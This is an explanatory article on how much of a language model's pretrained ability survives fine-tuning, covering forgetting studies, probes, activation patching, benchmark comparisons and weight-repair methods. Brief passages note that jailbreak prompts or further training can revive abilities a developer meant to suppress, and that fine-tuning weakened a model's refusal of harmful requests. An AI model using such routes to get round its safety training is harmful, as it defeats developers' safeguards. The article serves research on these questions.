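# What a language model keeps of its pretraining after fine-tuning for a task

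## What fine-tuning does and what it means to keep an ability

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that engineers set in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the network processes a very broad corpus of web pages, books and code. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, narrower dataset. The model is called a *base model* before fine-tuning and a *tuned model* afterwards.

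Suppose a boiler company wants a model to answer customers' questions, and starts from a base model that can translate French, write Python and summarise a contract when suitably prompted. The company collects a few thousand past questions with good replies from its staff and trains the model to reproduce those replies. This is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which usually keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token and changes only the text. The company may then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model writes replies, a human rater or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The company also usually updates the weights in smaller steps than were used in pretraining. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) use the word fine-tuning only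 for continued training on a smaller dataset at a learning rate (the factor that sets how far each update moves the weights) that is often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average.

The network uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update that improves its answers about boiler pressure also changes weights it needs for translating French, even though nothing in the firm's data is meant to stop it translating. Any change in its translation is a side effect, and nobody can determine it from the training objective.

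Whether the general abilities survive matters to the firm and to other people. If they do, the boiler assistant behaves narrowly but can still do much more, and a user with an unusual prompt, or anyone able to train it a little more, may be able to use its other abilities, including ones the developer meant to remove. If they don't, the product is safer in one respect but worse at handling customers' questions that stray from its task. The same issue underlies a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could deliver advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, and that a service such as translation can stay bounded while drawing on knowledge of indefinite scope. He had pictured specialised systems, but four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he observed that a single general technology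 now provides many of the services, with fine-tuning, RL and prompts adapting it to each.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers used to expect a neural network to lose old abilities when it was trained on something new. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 facts involving two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, then to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forgot more gradually in an experiment that McCloskey and Cohen later tried to match, in which subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then had to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist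 models of recognition memory*, found that networks that studied items one after another also rapidly lost well-learned information as they learned new information. French credits McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Ratcliff's with bringing this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, to the field's attention.

French's explanation starts from the weights, which the ones and the twos share. After the network has learned the ones, training on the twos moves its weights to a new setting based only on whether it gets the twos right. At some points between the old setting and the new one, even a small change in the weights wrecks what the network learned before.

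This early literature gives two reasons to temper the conclusion. First, both original studies counted a pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its learned value, so a network that was slightly off on one unit scored the same as a network with nothing left. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured *savings*, the time a network needs to relearn the original material, and often found that a network that had apparently lost everything could recover it very quickly. French adds that later work also found forgetting that could not be reversed so quickly. Second, at a workshop that French summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, Hetherington showed that prior training on many similar items could virtually eliminate the interference, because the new items then overlapped less with one another inside the network. A pretrained language model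 looks more like Hetherington's network than like McCloskey and Cohen's, which began with no knowledge. That is a reason to doubt that the addition result carries over, but these toy problems were too small and regular to prove that it doesn't.

### Three outcomes that look alike from outside

Suppose a user asks the boiler assistant to translate a paragraph of Proust, and it replies that it can only help with heating. Jain and colleagues list three things that fine-tuning may have done to an ability, such as translation, that a model no longer shows.

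When a model fine-tuned for customer service refuses to translate, fine-tuning may have done one of three things, and the customer sees the same reply in each case. It may have *minimally transformed* the ability to translate, for example by negating it. The network still does most or all of the translation, and a small addition near the end turns the result into a refusal. Fine-tuning may instead have *deleted* the ability, so that no part of the network computes a translation any more. Or it may have *amplified another ability*. The base model could always produce a polite customer-service reply, and training made that reply so much more likely that the model never translates, though its ability to do so is unchanged.

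To tell the cases apart one needs a notion of ability that doesn't stop at the output, and Jain and colleagues supply a formal one. They split an input $x$ into a part $x_i$ that identifies which job to do ("translate this") and a part $x_d$ that holds the material (the paragraph). A capability $C$ is then a function $f_C$ from material to correct answers. A model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses $C$ if, for every input in the relevant range, there is some layer $l \le L$ at which

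$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d),$$

where $\mathrm{Read}_l$ is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers at that layer. So the correct answer may exist halfway through the network and never reach the user. The definition also ties an ability to a range of inputs: an 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers of up to 8 bits, and a model may recognise sentiment in one language and fail in another. They call this an idealisation, and it is a severe one for real language models, which rarely get every case right even before fine-tuning.

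In these terms, the minimally transformed ability is $g \circ f_C$, the old function followed by a small learned map $g$. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a *wrapper* when they can locate it in particular components, and they mostly found wrappers in their artificial tasks. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right that later training mainly teaches format and style, we would expect something similar in full-sized models.

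### Five senses of "kept"

Researchers who report that a model has kept an ability, or lost it, may have tested any of five different things.

The simplest test of whether a tuned model has kept an ability is whether it still does the task when someone asks in the normal way. Benchmark scores measure this, and users care about it. But it is a weak test of whether the ability has been lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens by warning that a lower score on a model's outputs does not imply that the network has lost the information behind them.

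Next, the tuned model may do the task only under a better prompt, such as a reworded request, a few worked examples, or an instruction to set the boiler role aside. Success under a special prompt but not a plain one suggests that the tuned model still has the ability but doesn't use it by default. Jain and colleagues say the success of jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-tuned model to misbehave, arguably supports the idea that tuning merely inhibits some abilities. However, a prompt with many worked examples can teach the task on the spot, so the success may come partly from the prompt. And if every prompt fails, the model may still have the ability, because a prompt nobody tried might work.

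A third possibility is that the information can still be read from inside the model. As each layer processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and the pattern by which these encode a piece of information is a *representation* of it. Researchers usually detect a representation with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of training a probe on the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model to predict which language an input sentence is in. If the layer had no information about the language, the probe's error would stay high.

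Probes can measure retained knowledge in much the same way. The protocol in *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs question and answer through the model, and takes the activations $h$ at the last token. At each layer a separate probe learns to estimate the probability that the answer is right, in essence

$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

with $w$ and $b$ fitted to the data and $\sigma$ squashing the result to between 0 and 1. The layer that does best on held-out development questions supplies the final score, an average over the correct answers in the test set. Note what the set-up asks of the model, though. The answer is already in the input, so a high score shows that the network registers Canberra as right for Australia's capital. It might still fail to come up with Canberra unaided.

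A model may not use the information a probe finds in it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states the established view that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it has any causal effect, and that hidden activations hold more information than the next-token predictions show. A tuned model could therefore pass every probe for French and still be unable to use those activations to write a French sentence. A probe can also miss information that the model has. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports work in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages. So if a linear probe fails after tuning, the model may still encode the information, but in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. A more powerful probe might find it, but the more a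 probe can compute by itself, the less its success shows about the model.

Another question is whether the fine-tuned model still uses the same components for a task. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts that together carry out a particular task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to a 2020 research programme that described networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. If the text contained A followed by B and A has just appeared again, one part finds the earlier A and another copies the B that followed it. Researchers can't tell from scores whether fine-tuning has left such a circuit in place, so they have to interfere with the network to find out.

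Their main tool is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from another, then watching the output. *PatchLens* (2026) works through a small case. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields Paris, and save its activations. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields Rome. Now run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one word position put in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. With $m$ for some measure of how strongly the model favours Paris, a convenient score is

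$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it brings about the whole change. Scores outside that range can occur, when a patch overshoots or pushes the wrong way. A base model and its tuned version normally have the same architecture, so researchers can also copy activations from one into the other.

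Copying a component's activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply "Paris" alone, disabling one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both.

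*Pruning* is a blunter method that removes weights or whole neurons and tests what the network does without them. Usually, a drop in performance shows that the deleted part mattered. Jain and colleagues instead look for neurons whose removal restores the old ability, as one would expect if those neurons were the wrapper.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that claiming a circuit requires several such results together: patching restores the behaviour, deletion destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. It also notes that several circuits may implement the same behaviour. A tuned model might translate exactly as well as before by a different route, in which case it has kept the ability in the everyday sense but lost it in the mechanistic one. Or the translation circuit might be intact while a wrapper downstream discards its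 result, so that the model no longer translates.

Lastly, an ability that has vanished from the output may return after brief retraining. Testing for this is a modern version of Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings measure. In *reverse fine-tuning*, Jain and colleagues train the tuned model again on a sample of its original kind of data and count the steps until the old behaviour reappears. Research on unlearning, which tries to make models lose particular knowledge, uses a variant. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains an unlearned model for two passes over paragraphs about the erased subject, excluding any that directly answer the test questions, and treats any accuracy that returns as a sign that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

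A model's fast relearning is persuasive evidence that it kept an ability only if its learning is compared with that of a control model that never had the ability and gets the same retraining. A model that had really lost its Portuguese would probably relearn it quickly if it still had Spanish, and retraining text that omits the answer to a question may still help a capable model infer it. Jain and colleagues include such controls. The gap between the two learning curves measures what fine-tuning left behind better than the speed of either.

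## Test scores before and after fine-tuning

The simplest way to see what fine-tuning has done to a model is to give it the same tests before and after. Most researchers then compare the two average scores, but the average can stay the same even if the model has lost answers that some users need. For example, if a base model and its tuned version each answer 70 of 100 history questions correctly, the tuned model may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost 15 of them and gained 15 others.

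Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models question by question. They collected almost 30 pairs, each consisting of a model before and after further training of a kind developers commonly use, and ran both versions on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Counting forgotten questions

In their scheme a model has forgotten a question if it answered correctly before the further training and wrongly afterwards. A question that goes from wrong to right counts as *backward transfer*, the field's usual name for an improvement on old material that comes from training on new material. Let $a_i$ be 1 when the model gets question $i$ right and 0 when it doesn't. Over $N$ questions the raw rates are

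$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}.$$

Average accuracy changes by $BT - F$. In the history example both rates are 15%, so the average doesn't move.

Guessing muddies these counts. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will disagree often enough to produce a raw forgetting rate of 25%, though neither knew anything to forget. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks uniformly among the $k$ options. Every lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ gets a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all the questions right by luck. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as the share of lucky answers before training times the error rate after it,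 and subtract that:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}),\ 0\right).$$

The same correction applies to backward transfer, and the amount subtracted is the same. The paper also reports an upper limit on forgetting, the share of questions the model really knew before fine-tuning, given by $(k\bar a^{\text{pre}}-1)/(k-1)$.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question improves, raw forgetting is 10 points. Before fine-tuning, $20/3 \approx 6.7\%$ of the answers are correct by luck. Afterwards, 30% are wrong, so the chance term is $6.7\% \times 30\% = 2$ points. Subtracting it leaves 8 points of adjusted forgetting. Harmon and colleagues give about 6 points for the same example, which doesn't follow from their formula. Adjusted forgetting can be at most $80 - 6.7 = 73.3$ points, so this model lost about a ninth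 of its original knowledge.

The correction is probably too small. It applies the model's overall error rate to the questions the model had guessed correctly, but those are the ones it's most likely to get wrong next time. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test and its knowledge doesn't change. If it guesses again, it will miss three quarters of the 6.7% of questions it had guessed correctly, which shows up as 5 points of raw forgetting. The formula removes only $6.7\% \times 20\% = 1.3$ of those points, so the corrected figure is still 3.7 points even though the model has forgotten nothing.

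Real models' scores seem to vary less than fresh random guessing would predict. One of the pairs involves INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion adjustable weights, or parameters (32B), that its developers tuned with reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues conjecture that the training left it largely unchanged, since it barely improved even on the target maths benchmarks. It shows 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer, compared with about 3 from fresh random guessing on four-option tests. So a change of a point or two in either direction means very little for a large model, and the margin is probably wider for small models, which guess more.

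### Four kinds of further training

Harmon and colleagues group the nearly 100 subjects in the 12 benchmarks into nine categories, whose names can be misleading. *Culture* consists of two tasks, one on understanding sports and one on recommending films. *Knowledge* combines an object-counting task, a reading-comprehension test, and two sections of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. Most of what people ordinarily call knowledge, such as history, law, medicine and physics, is in *Liberal Arts* and *Science & Tech*.

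The table below gives the chance-adjusted totals from Harmon and colleagues for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, as percentages of all questions. "Known before" is the ceiling. It differs slightly between their tables even for the same starting model, so Qwen2.5-7B appears with both 60.4 and 58.6.

| Further training | Resulting model | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
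| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 50.1 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
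| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| The same, much data from mixed subjects | OpenThinker3 7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Developers sometimes specialise a general model by continuing its pretraining on a large corpus from one field, as Alibaba did to make the code and maths versions of its Qwen2.5 models. Across four sizes, the code versions lost between 6.4 and 8.0 points and gained between 4.2 and 6.2. The 7B code version got about one in eight of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong, though an average score would show a drop of only a couple of points. The maths version did worse, losing 20.0 points in Liberal Arts out of a possible 74.2. It even lost more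 than it gained (7.5 points against 4.3) on the multiple-choice questions in the Maths category.

*Instruction tuning* trains a base model on requests and good responses so that it does what users ask. The gains from this training roughly match or exceed the losses, which are very uneven. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 points in Culture and 20.6 in Knowledge, but only 7.6 in Liberal Arts and 5.9 in Science & Tech. Culture consists of two tasks, so its large drop reflects those tasks more than the model's understanding of the world. The large gains are in maths, where Llama gained 19.3 points and the Qwen2.5 models gained between 15.9 and 19.0.

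Part of that gain comes from letting the tuned models write out their reasoning, rather than from what they learned in instruction tuning. Harmon and colleagues let these models reason step by step before answering, but on MMLU, which supplies most of the maths questions, they gave base models example questions and answers without any reasoning. The gain was much smaller when they tested both the code versions of Qwen2.5 and the originals as base models, with the code versions scoring only 2.4 to 3.4 points higher in maths.

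Reasoning training teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Developers do it by SFT on chains that a stronger model wrote, or by RL with a reward for correct answers. When they start from a base model, the losses are about the same as from instruction tuning, but the gains are larger, up to 35.0 points in maths for a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Harmon and colleagues think that much of this gain, too, reflects better instruction following. To separate better reasoning from better instruction following, they looked at models that had already been instruction-tuned.

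With little data, as in the s1.1 and LIMO models, reasoning training on top of instruction tuning changes little in either direction, and forgetting ranges from 2.6 to 7.7 points. With a lot of data, the results vary widely. For OpenThinker2, at 32B, forgetting was 2.9 points and the gain was 5.3. For a 7B and a 14B model trained heavily on code reasoning, forgetting was 17.7 and 14.9 points, and the gains were about 6. Harmon and colleagues suspect that models forget less when trained on a broad mix of subjects than on a narrow one, but they found no single factor that explained all the cases, and they call these results preliminary.

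Among all these kinds of further training, the largest total loss is 28.8 points, for OpenMath2, an 8B maths model. Harmon and colleagues list it among the models that started from an instruction-tuned parent, but its starting scores match those of the Llama 3.1 base model in every category. The figure therefore seems to measure the total loss from the base model, and can't be compared with the others in its group.

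### Lost facts and unreadable answers

A program marks these tests. Harmon and colleagues instructed the models to end with a line such as "Answer: B", with no extra punctuation, and a correct answer written any other way may score zero. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be a failure to follow that instruction.

In several of the worst cases, much of the drop seems to come from how the models answered rather than from lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that OpenCodeReasoner, which its developers had tuned heavily on programming problems, gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers. The Nemotron Code Reasoning models often put the answer inside Python code. When asked about a US president in chat format, Qwen2.5-Coder might reply and then continue into code that contained other possible answers. The code models appeared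 to have forgotten a great deal in that format. When the researchers tested the same weights with a few worked examples before the question instead, the loss shrank to the 6 to 8 points reported above.

The drop for Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct is harder to explain away. Its score fell 21.4 points, from 50% to about 30%, with losses in every category. Its starting scores match those of R1-Distill-Qwen 7B exactly, so the two models evidently come from the same parent, yet R1-Distill-Qwen 7B lost only 8.7 points. The maths specialisation they both inherited therefore can't explain the difference. Harmon and colleagues attribute most of it to poor adherence to the prompt, but they also saw the model sometimes produce random text in several languages, which is a worse problem than formatting, whatever facts its weights still encode.

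Gains in test scores are ambiguous in the same way. Base models often need a carefully built prompt to use what they know. Instruction tuning removes that need, so a model can start answering a question correctly without having learned anything about the subject. Harmon and colleagues say that their own measure, adjusted forgetting, may record a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has, and that backward transfer may record success at bringing it out.

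### Reports of heavier loss

Harmon and colleagues conclude that ordinary post-training erodes knowledge less than research on continual learning (training a network on one thing after another) suggests. They list ten earlier studies of language models and rate most as showing high forgetting. Yun Luo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Luo and colleagues cited earlier, tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters and reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU.

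Differences in training data may explain much of the gap. Developers usually train a general assistant on many kinds of request at once, while experiments on forgetting often use narrow tasks. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven narrow tasks each and tested the resulting 14 models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Thirteen of the 14 lost at least 3 points on at least one benchmark. In the worst case, tuning Qwen on medical questions lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%.

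That collapse was unusual, though. Of the 126 combinations of model, task and benchmark, 30 got worse by 3 points or more, 55 got better, and 41 hardly changed. Nineteen of the 30 declines were under 10 points. Harmon's objection to averages also applies to averaging over the nine benchmarks, which would have hidden the GSM8K collapse behind the improvements.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found heavier losses in *CapTrack*, in their case because they tested more than knowledge. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, for legal and medical work. The SFT mixture had 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain. They then ran 28 benchmarks in three groups, covering what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. They reported every result as a percentage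 change from the model before fine-tuning.

After legal training, an 80B Qwen model gained 0.4% in factual accuracy and 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, so it would have passed a conventional check. But its score on tests in other languages fell by 16.4%. Across the study, supervised fine-tuning lowered multilingual performance by as much as 29.4%, with the largest drop in the Llama models. It also made some models much more likely to refuse requests that left out details. Compliance with such requests fell 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. Both models' answers also became more than a third less verbose.

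These numbers combine clear losses with changes that may not be losses. For example, a lawyer's assistant that answers in half the words has changed its habits, but some users would prefer the shorter answers. Thede and colleagues accept that some of the changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. Because their headline figure, an average decline of 12.66% after SFT, includes both kinds of change, it can't be compared with Harmon's 8 points of forgotten questions. On factual knowledge and skills alone, Llama declined by 4.3% and Gemma by 11.3%, mostly in maths and code, and Qwen stayed stable. These results are much closer to Harmon's.

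They also tested whether narrow data caused the forgetting by training the medium-sized models on Tulu 3, a general mixture of instructions and preferences, instead of the legal data, with everything else the same. The general data helped some abilities and hurt others, with no consistent advantage. Half of the legal mixture was already general, so a broad mixture may still protect a model better than training on a single task like MedQA, but making the data broader than the legal mixture didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

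### Do larger models forget less?

Researchers have reported opposite results on how a model's size affects forgetting. According to Harmon and colleagues, Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found that larger pretrained networks forget less, in experiments with image and text models of up to about 100 million parameters. Yun Luo and colleagues found that among language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more. All of these models are small by today's standards.

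In Harmon's own data, forgetting after instruction tuning falls from 8.5 points for the 3B version of Qwen2.5 to 6.7 for the 32B version. The fall is steeper for the code versions of the same family, from 13.0 to 8.4, and the s1.1 models go from 7.7 at 7B to 3.9 at 32B. After continued pretraining on code, the loss as a share of each model's prior knowledge also falls with size, at 13%, 13%, 11% and 9% for the four sizes. The loss in points does not fall steadily (6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4) because larger models have more knowledge to lose.

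Leftover noise from guessing could produce some of this pattern. By the calculation given earlier, a model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random would show 4.7 points of adjusted forgetting with no change in its knowledge, and a model that knows 72% would show 3.8. The 3B and 32B Qwen models are close to these two cases, so the noise might account for up to half of the 1.8-point gap between them after instruction tuning. It would explain only about a fifth of the gap between the small and large s1.1 models.

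Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size from 4B to 80B, though smaller models lost more in a few areas, such as citing sources correctly. They trained all their models with one fixed configuration, whereas Harmon and colleagues compared finished products, and a company that releases a 32B model has probably adjusted the data and settings to suit that size. Harmon's trend may therefore partly reflect more careful tuning of the flagship models. Harmon's instruction-tuned Qwen models differ by only 0.3 points between 3B and 7B, where the range overlaps with Luo's, so the two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Neither study gives much reason to expect a very large model to avoid such losses. DeepSeek's developers reported that instruction tuning made even their 67B model worse at completing sentences.

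### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

RL reinforces answers that the model wrote itself, so one would expect it to change the model's behavior less than SFT does. Harmon and colleagues didn't separate the two methods in their results, because they saw similar forgetting and gains from both. But they compared models from different companies, with different data and different amounts of training, and these differences could easily hide a difference between the methods.

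*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B-Base trained on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. The SFT versions learned from solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. One SFT version learned from solutions with long "thinking" passages and the other from solutions without them. The RL version wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for a correct final answer. The researchers tested all the versions on maths, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning.

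| Average score (%) | Base model | SFT, with thinking | SFT, without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

RL improved maths the most and improved the unrelated tasks as well. Both SFT models got better at maths and much worse at the rest. On IFEval the base model scored 69.2, the SFT models 42.3 and 41.4, and the RL model 70.0. The other reasoning tasks were less one-sided. All three tuned models leapt from 10.7 to between 65 and 70 on a planning benchmark, and on coding the SFT models fell from 29.7 to 21.9 and 23.5 while the RL model rose to 40.6. (Huan and colleagues print the RL model's average on these other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

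The *transferability index* summarises such results as the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in maths. It's a poor guide to how much a model has kept. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the SFT model without thinking kept more of its score than the one with thinking, 29.0 against 21.1. Yet its index is about six times as negative, −250 against −41, because it gained very little in maths and the index divides by that gain.

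Huan and colleagues compared, word by word, what each tuned model wrote with what the base model ranked as likely. When asked for an email to a boss announcing a resignation, the RL model departed from the base model's top-ranked words in 14 places and the SFT model in 158. Many of the SFT model's new words were "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", because it had learned to think aloud whatever the task. That habit could lower scores on tests that check for a short answer or an exact format. The SFT model's drop from 35.7 to 2.3 on HaluEval, a test of spotting hallucinations, is therefore weak evidence that it had lost the ability to spot them. It may well have been thinking aloud instead of answering the question. The scores alone can't settle this, and neither can the researchers' measure of how far each model's internal activations had moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, the SFT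 model with thinking had moved about as far as the RL model (38.2 against 36.9), but it scored 21.1 and the RL model scored 53.2.

Other evidence on RL is mixed. Thede and colleagues tried *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which is related to RL in that it trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. DPO lowered scores by 2.4% to 2.7% on average, depending on the data, against 12.66% for SFT. They also tried GRPO, the RL method that Huan and colleagues used. The average drop was similar to DPO's, although some models got noticeably worse at following instructions. But among Harmon's models trained for reasoning from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct forgot the most, and its developers had used GRPO. It forgot more than twice as much as R1-Distill-Qwen, which was trained with SFT from the same parent, so RL can evidently damage a model badly too. In the one experiment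 that held the starting model and the problems fixed, RL did much less harm than SFT, but that experiment used a single 14B model, which is too little to generalise from with much confidence.

### Restoring lost scores

Some researchers try to restore lost scores after fine-tuning. A repair that works without teaching the model anything new can be evidence that the model kept the knowledge, depending on where the repaired model gets its answers.

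Abro and Tahir repair a tuned model using only its weights and those of the model it came from. They subtract one from the other to get the change that tuning made, $\Delta = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$, for each weight matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits $\Delta$ into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. They keep the patterns whose strength is above a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength, and discard the others. Adding what is left, $\Delta^*$, back to the original weights gives the repaired matrix

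$$W^* = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta^*.$$

The theory is that a few strong patterns encode the new task, and that many weak ones are noise that builds up because training uses small random batches and nothing in the objective removes it.

The repair recovered an average of 81% of the lost points across the 30 damaged cases and kept 73% of the gains on benchmarks that tuning had improved. The tuned models also kept 97% of their score on the task they were tuned for. The GSM8K collapse was the only decline of more than 40 points, and the repair recovered 88% of it, raising the score from 1% to about 82%. The repair also partly reversed unintended damage to safety training. The Llama model refused 88.0% of harmful requests before tuning on a task unrelated to safety, 75.5% after tuning, and 84.0% after the repair.

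The repair used no maths problems or examples of refusals, so it can't have taught the model those skills. But it did restore much of the original weights, and the original model could do school maths, so the recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had that ability. The result does show that the loss wasn't necessary for the medical skill, because the repair reversed most of the loss and kept most of the skill. It also suggests that the damage came from many weak changes spread over the weights, and that the strong changes did comparatively little harm.

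Averaging the weights of the two models recovered almost as much of the loss, 76%, but lost more of the gains. Averaging isn't always safe. When Harmon and colleagues blended OpenThinker3 with the instruction-tuned model it came from, one blend scored 33.5 points lower than that model and often repeated the same words without ever answering. They suspect that the weights of the two models had drifted too far apart. Thede and colleagues found the usual trade-off, in which models blended with more of their original weights forgot less but also learned less law.

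*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tuned model's weights unchanged, so its result is more informative about what the tuned model still has. The method attaches a small side network that takes the model's internal activations as input and adds a correction just before the model chooses its next word. A gate in the side network sets how much of the correction to apply, based on the prompt. It should open for general questions and stay shut for questions from the domain the model was tuned for, leaving the model's behavior on those questions unchanged.

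Training a side network for every tuned model would take a lot of computation, so they also trained a second network to generate the side networks' weights. Its input is the average difference between the tuned model's activations and the base model's on 150 general prompts. They tested this in six cases, covering two base models and three domains not used to train the second network. With the generated side networks, the tuned models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their domain score.

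The side network has about 10 million parameters, around 0.13% of the size of the model it repairs. A network that small is unlikely to hold the science, common sense and programming knowledge that the 15 benchmarks test, so most of the repaired model's correct answers probably still come from the tuned model. One network can also generate repairs for unfamiliar domains, which suggests that different kinds of tuning cause similar damage. That makes more sense if tuning disturbs how models use their knowledge than if it deletes particular facts.

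There are two reasons to be cautious about this recovery. Tang and colleagues tuned their models with LoRA, which leaves the base weights frozen, so fine-tuning could not have overwritten the knowledge in those weights. They also trained the side networks on labelled general questions, and most of the benchmarks are multiple choice. The side network could therefore raise scores partly by teaching the model to choose better among options, which would help even a model that had forgotten nothing. To find out how much of the recovery is real, one could attach a side network trained in the same way to the untuned base model and measure how much its scores rise.

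## How few examples a pretrained model needs

Researchers can also judge how much of a tuned model's ability comes from pretraining by how little further training the model needs to become useful. A base model is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by repeating it, inventing more questions or drifting into background material. If fine-tuning on a tiny dataset fixes this, the model can't have learned everything it knows afterwards from that dataset.

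*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) turned this idea into the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the further training that makes the model a helpful assistant, teaches only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, the question "How do I bleed a radiator?" might open an exam paper, a forum thread or a joke on the web, and a base model could continue in any of these styles. Tuning makes it answer as an assistant would.

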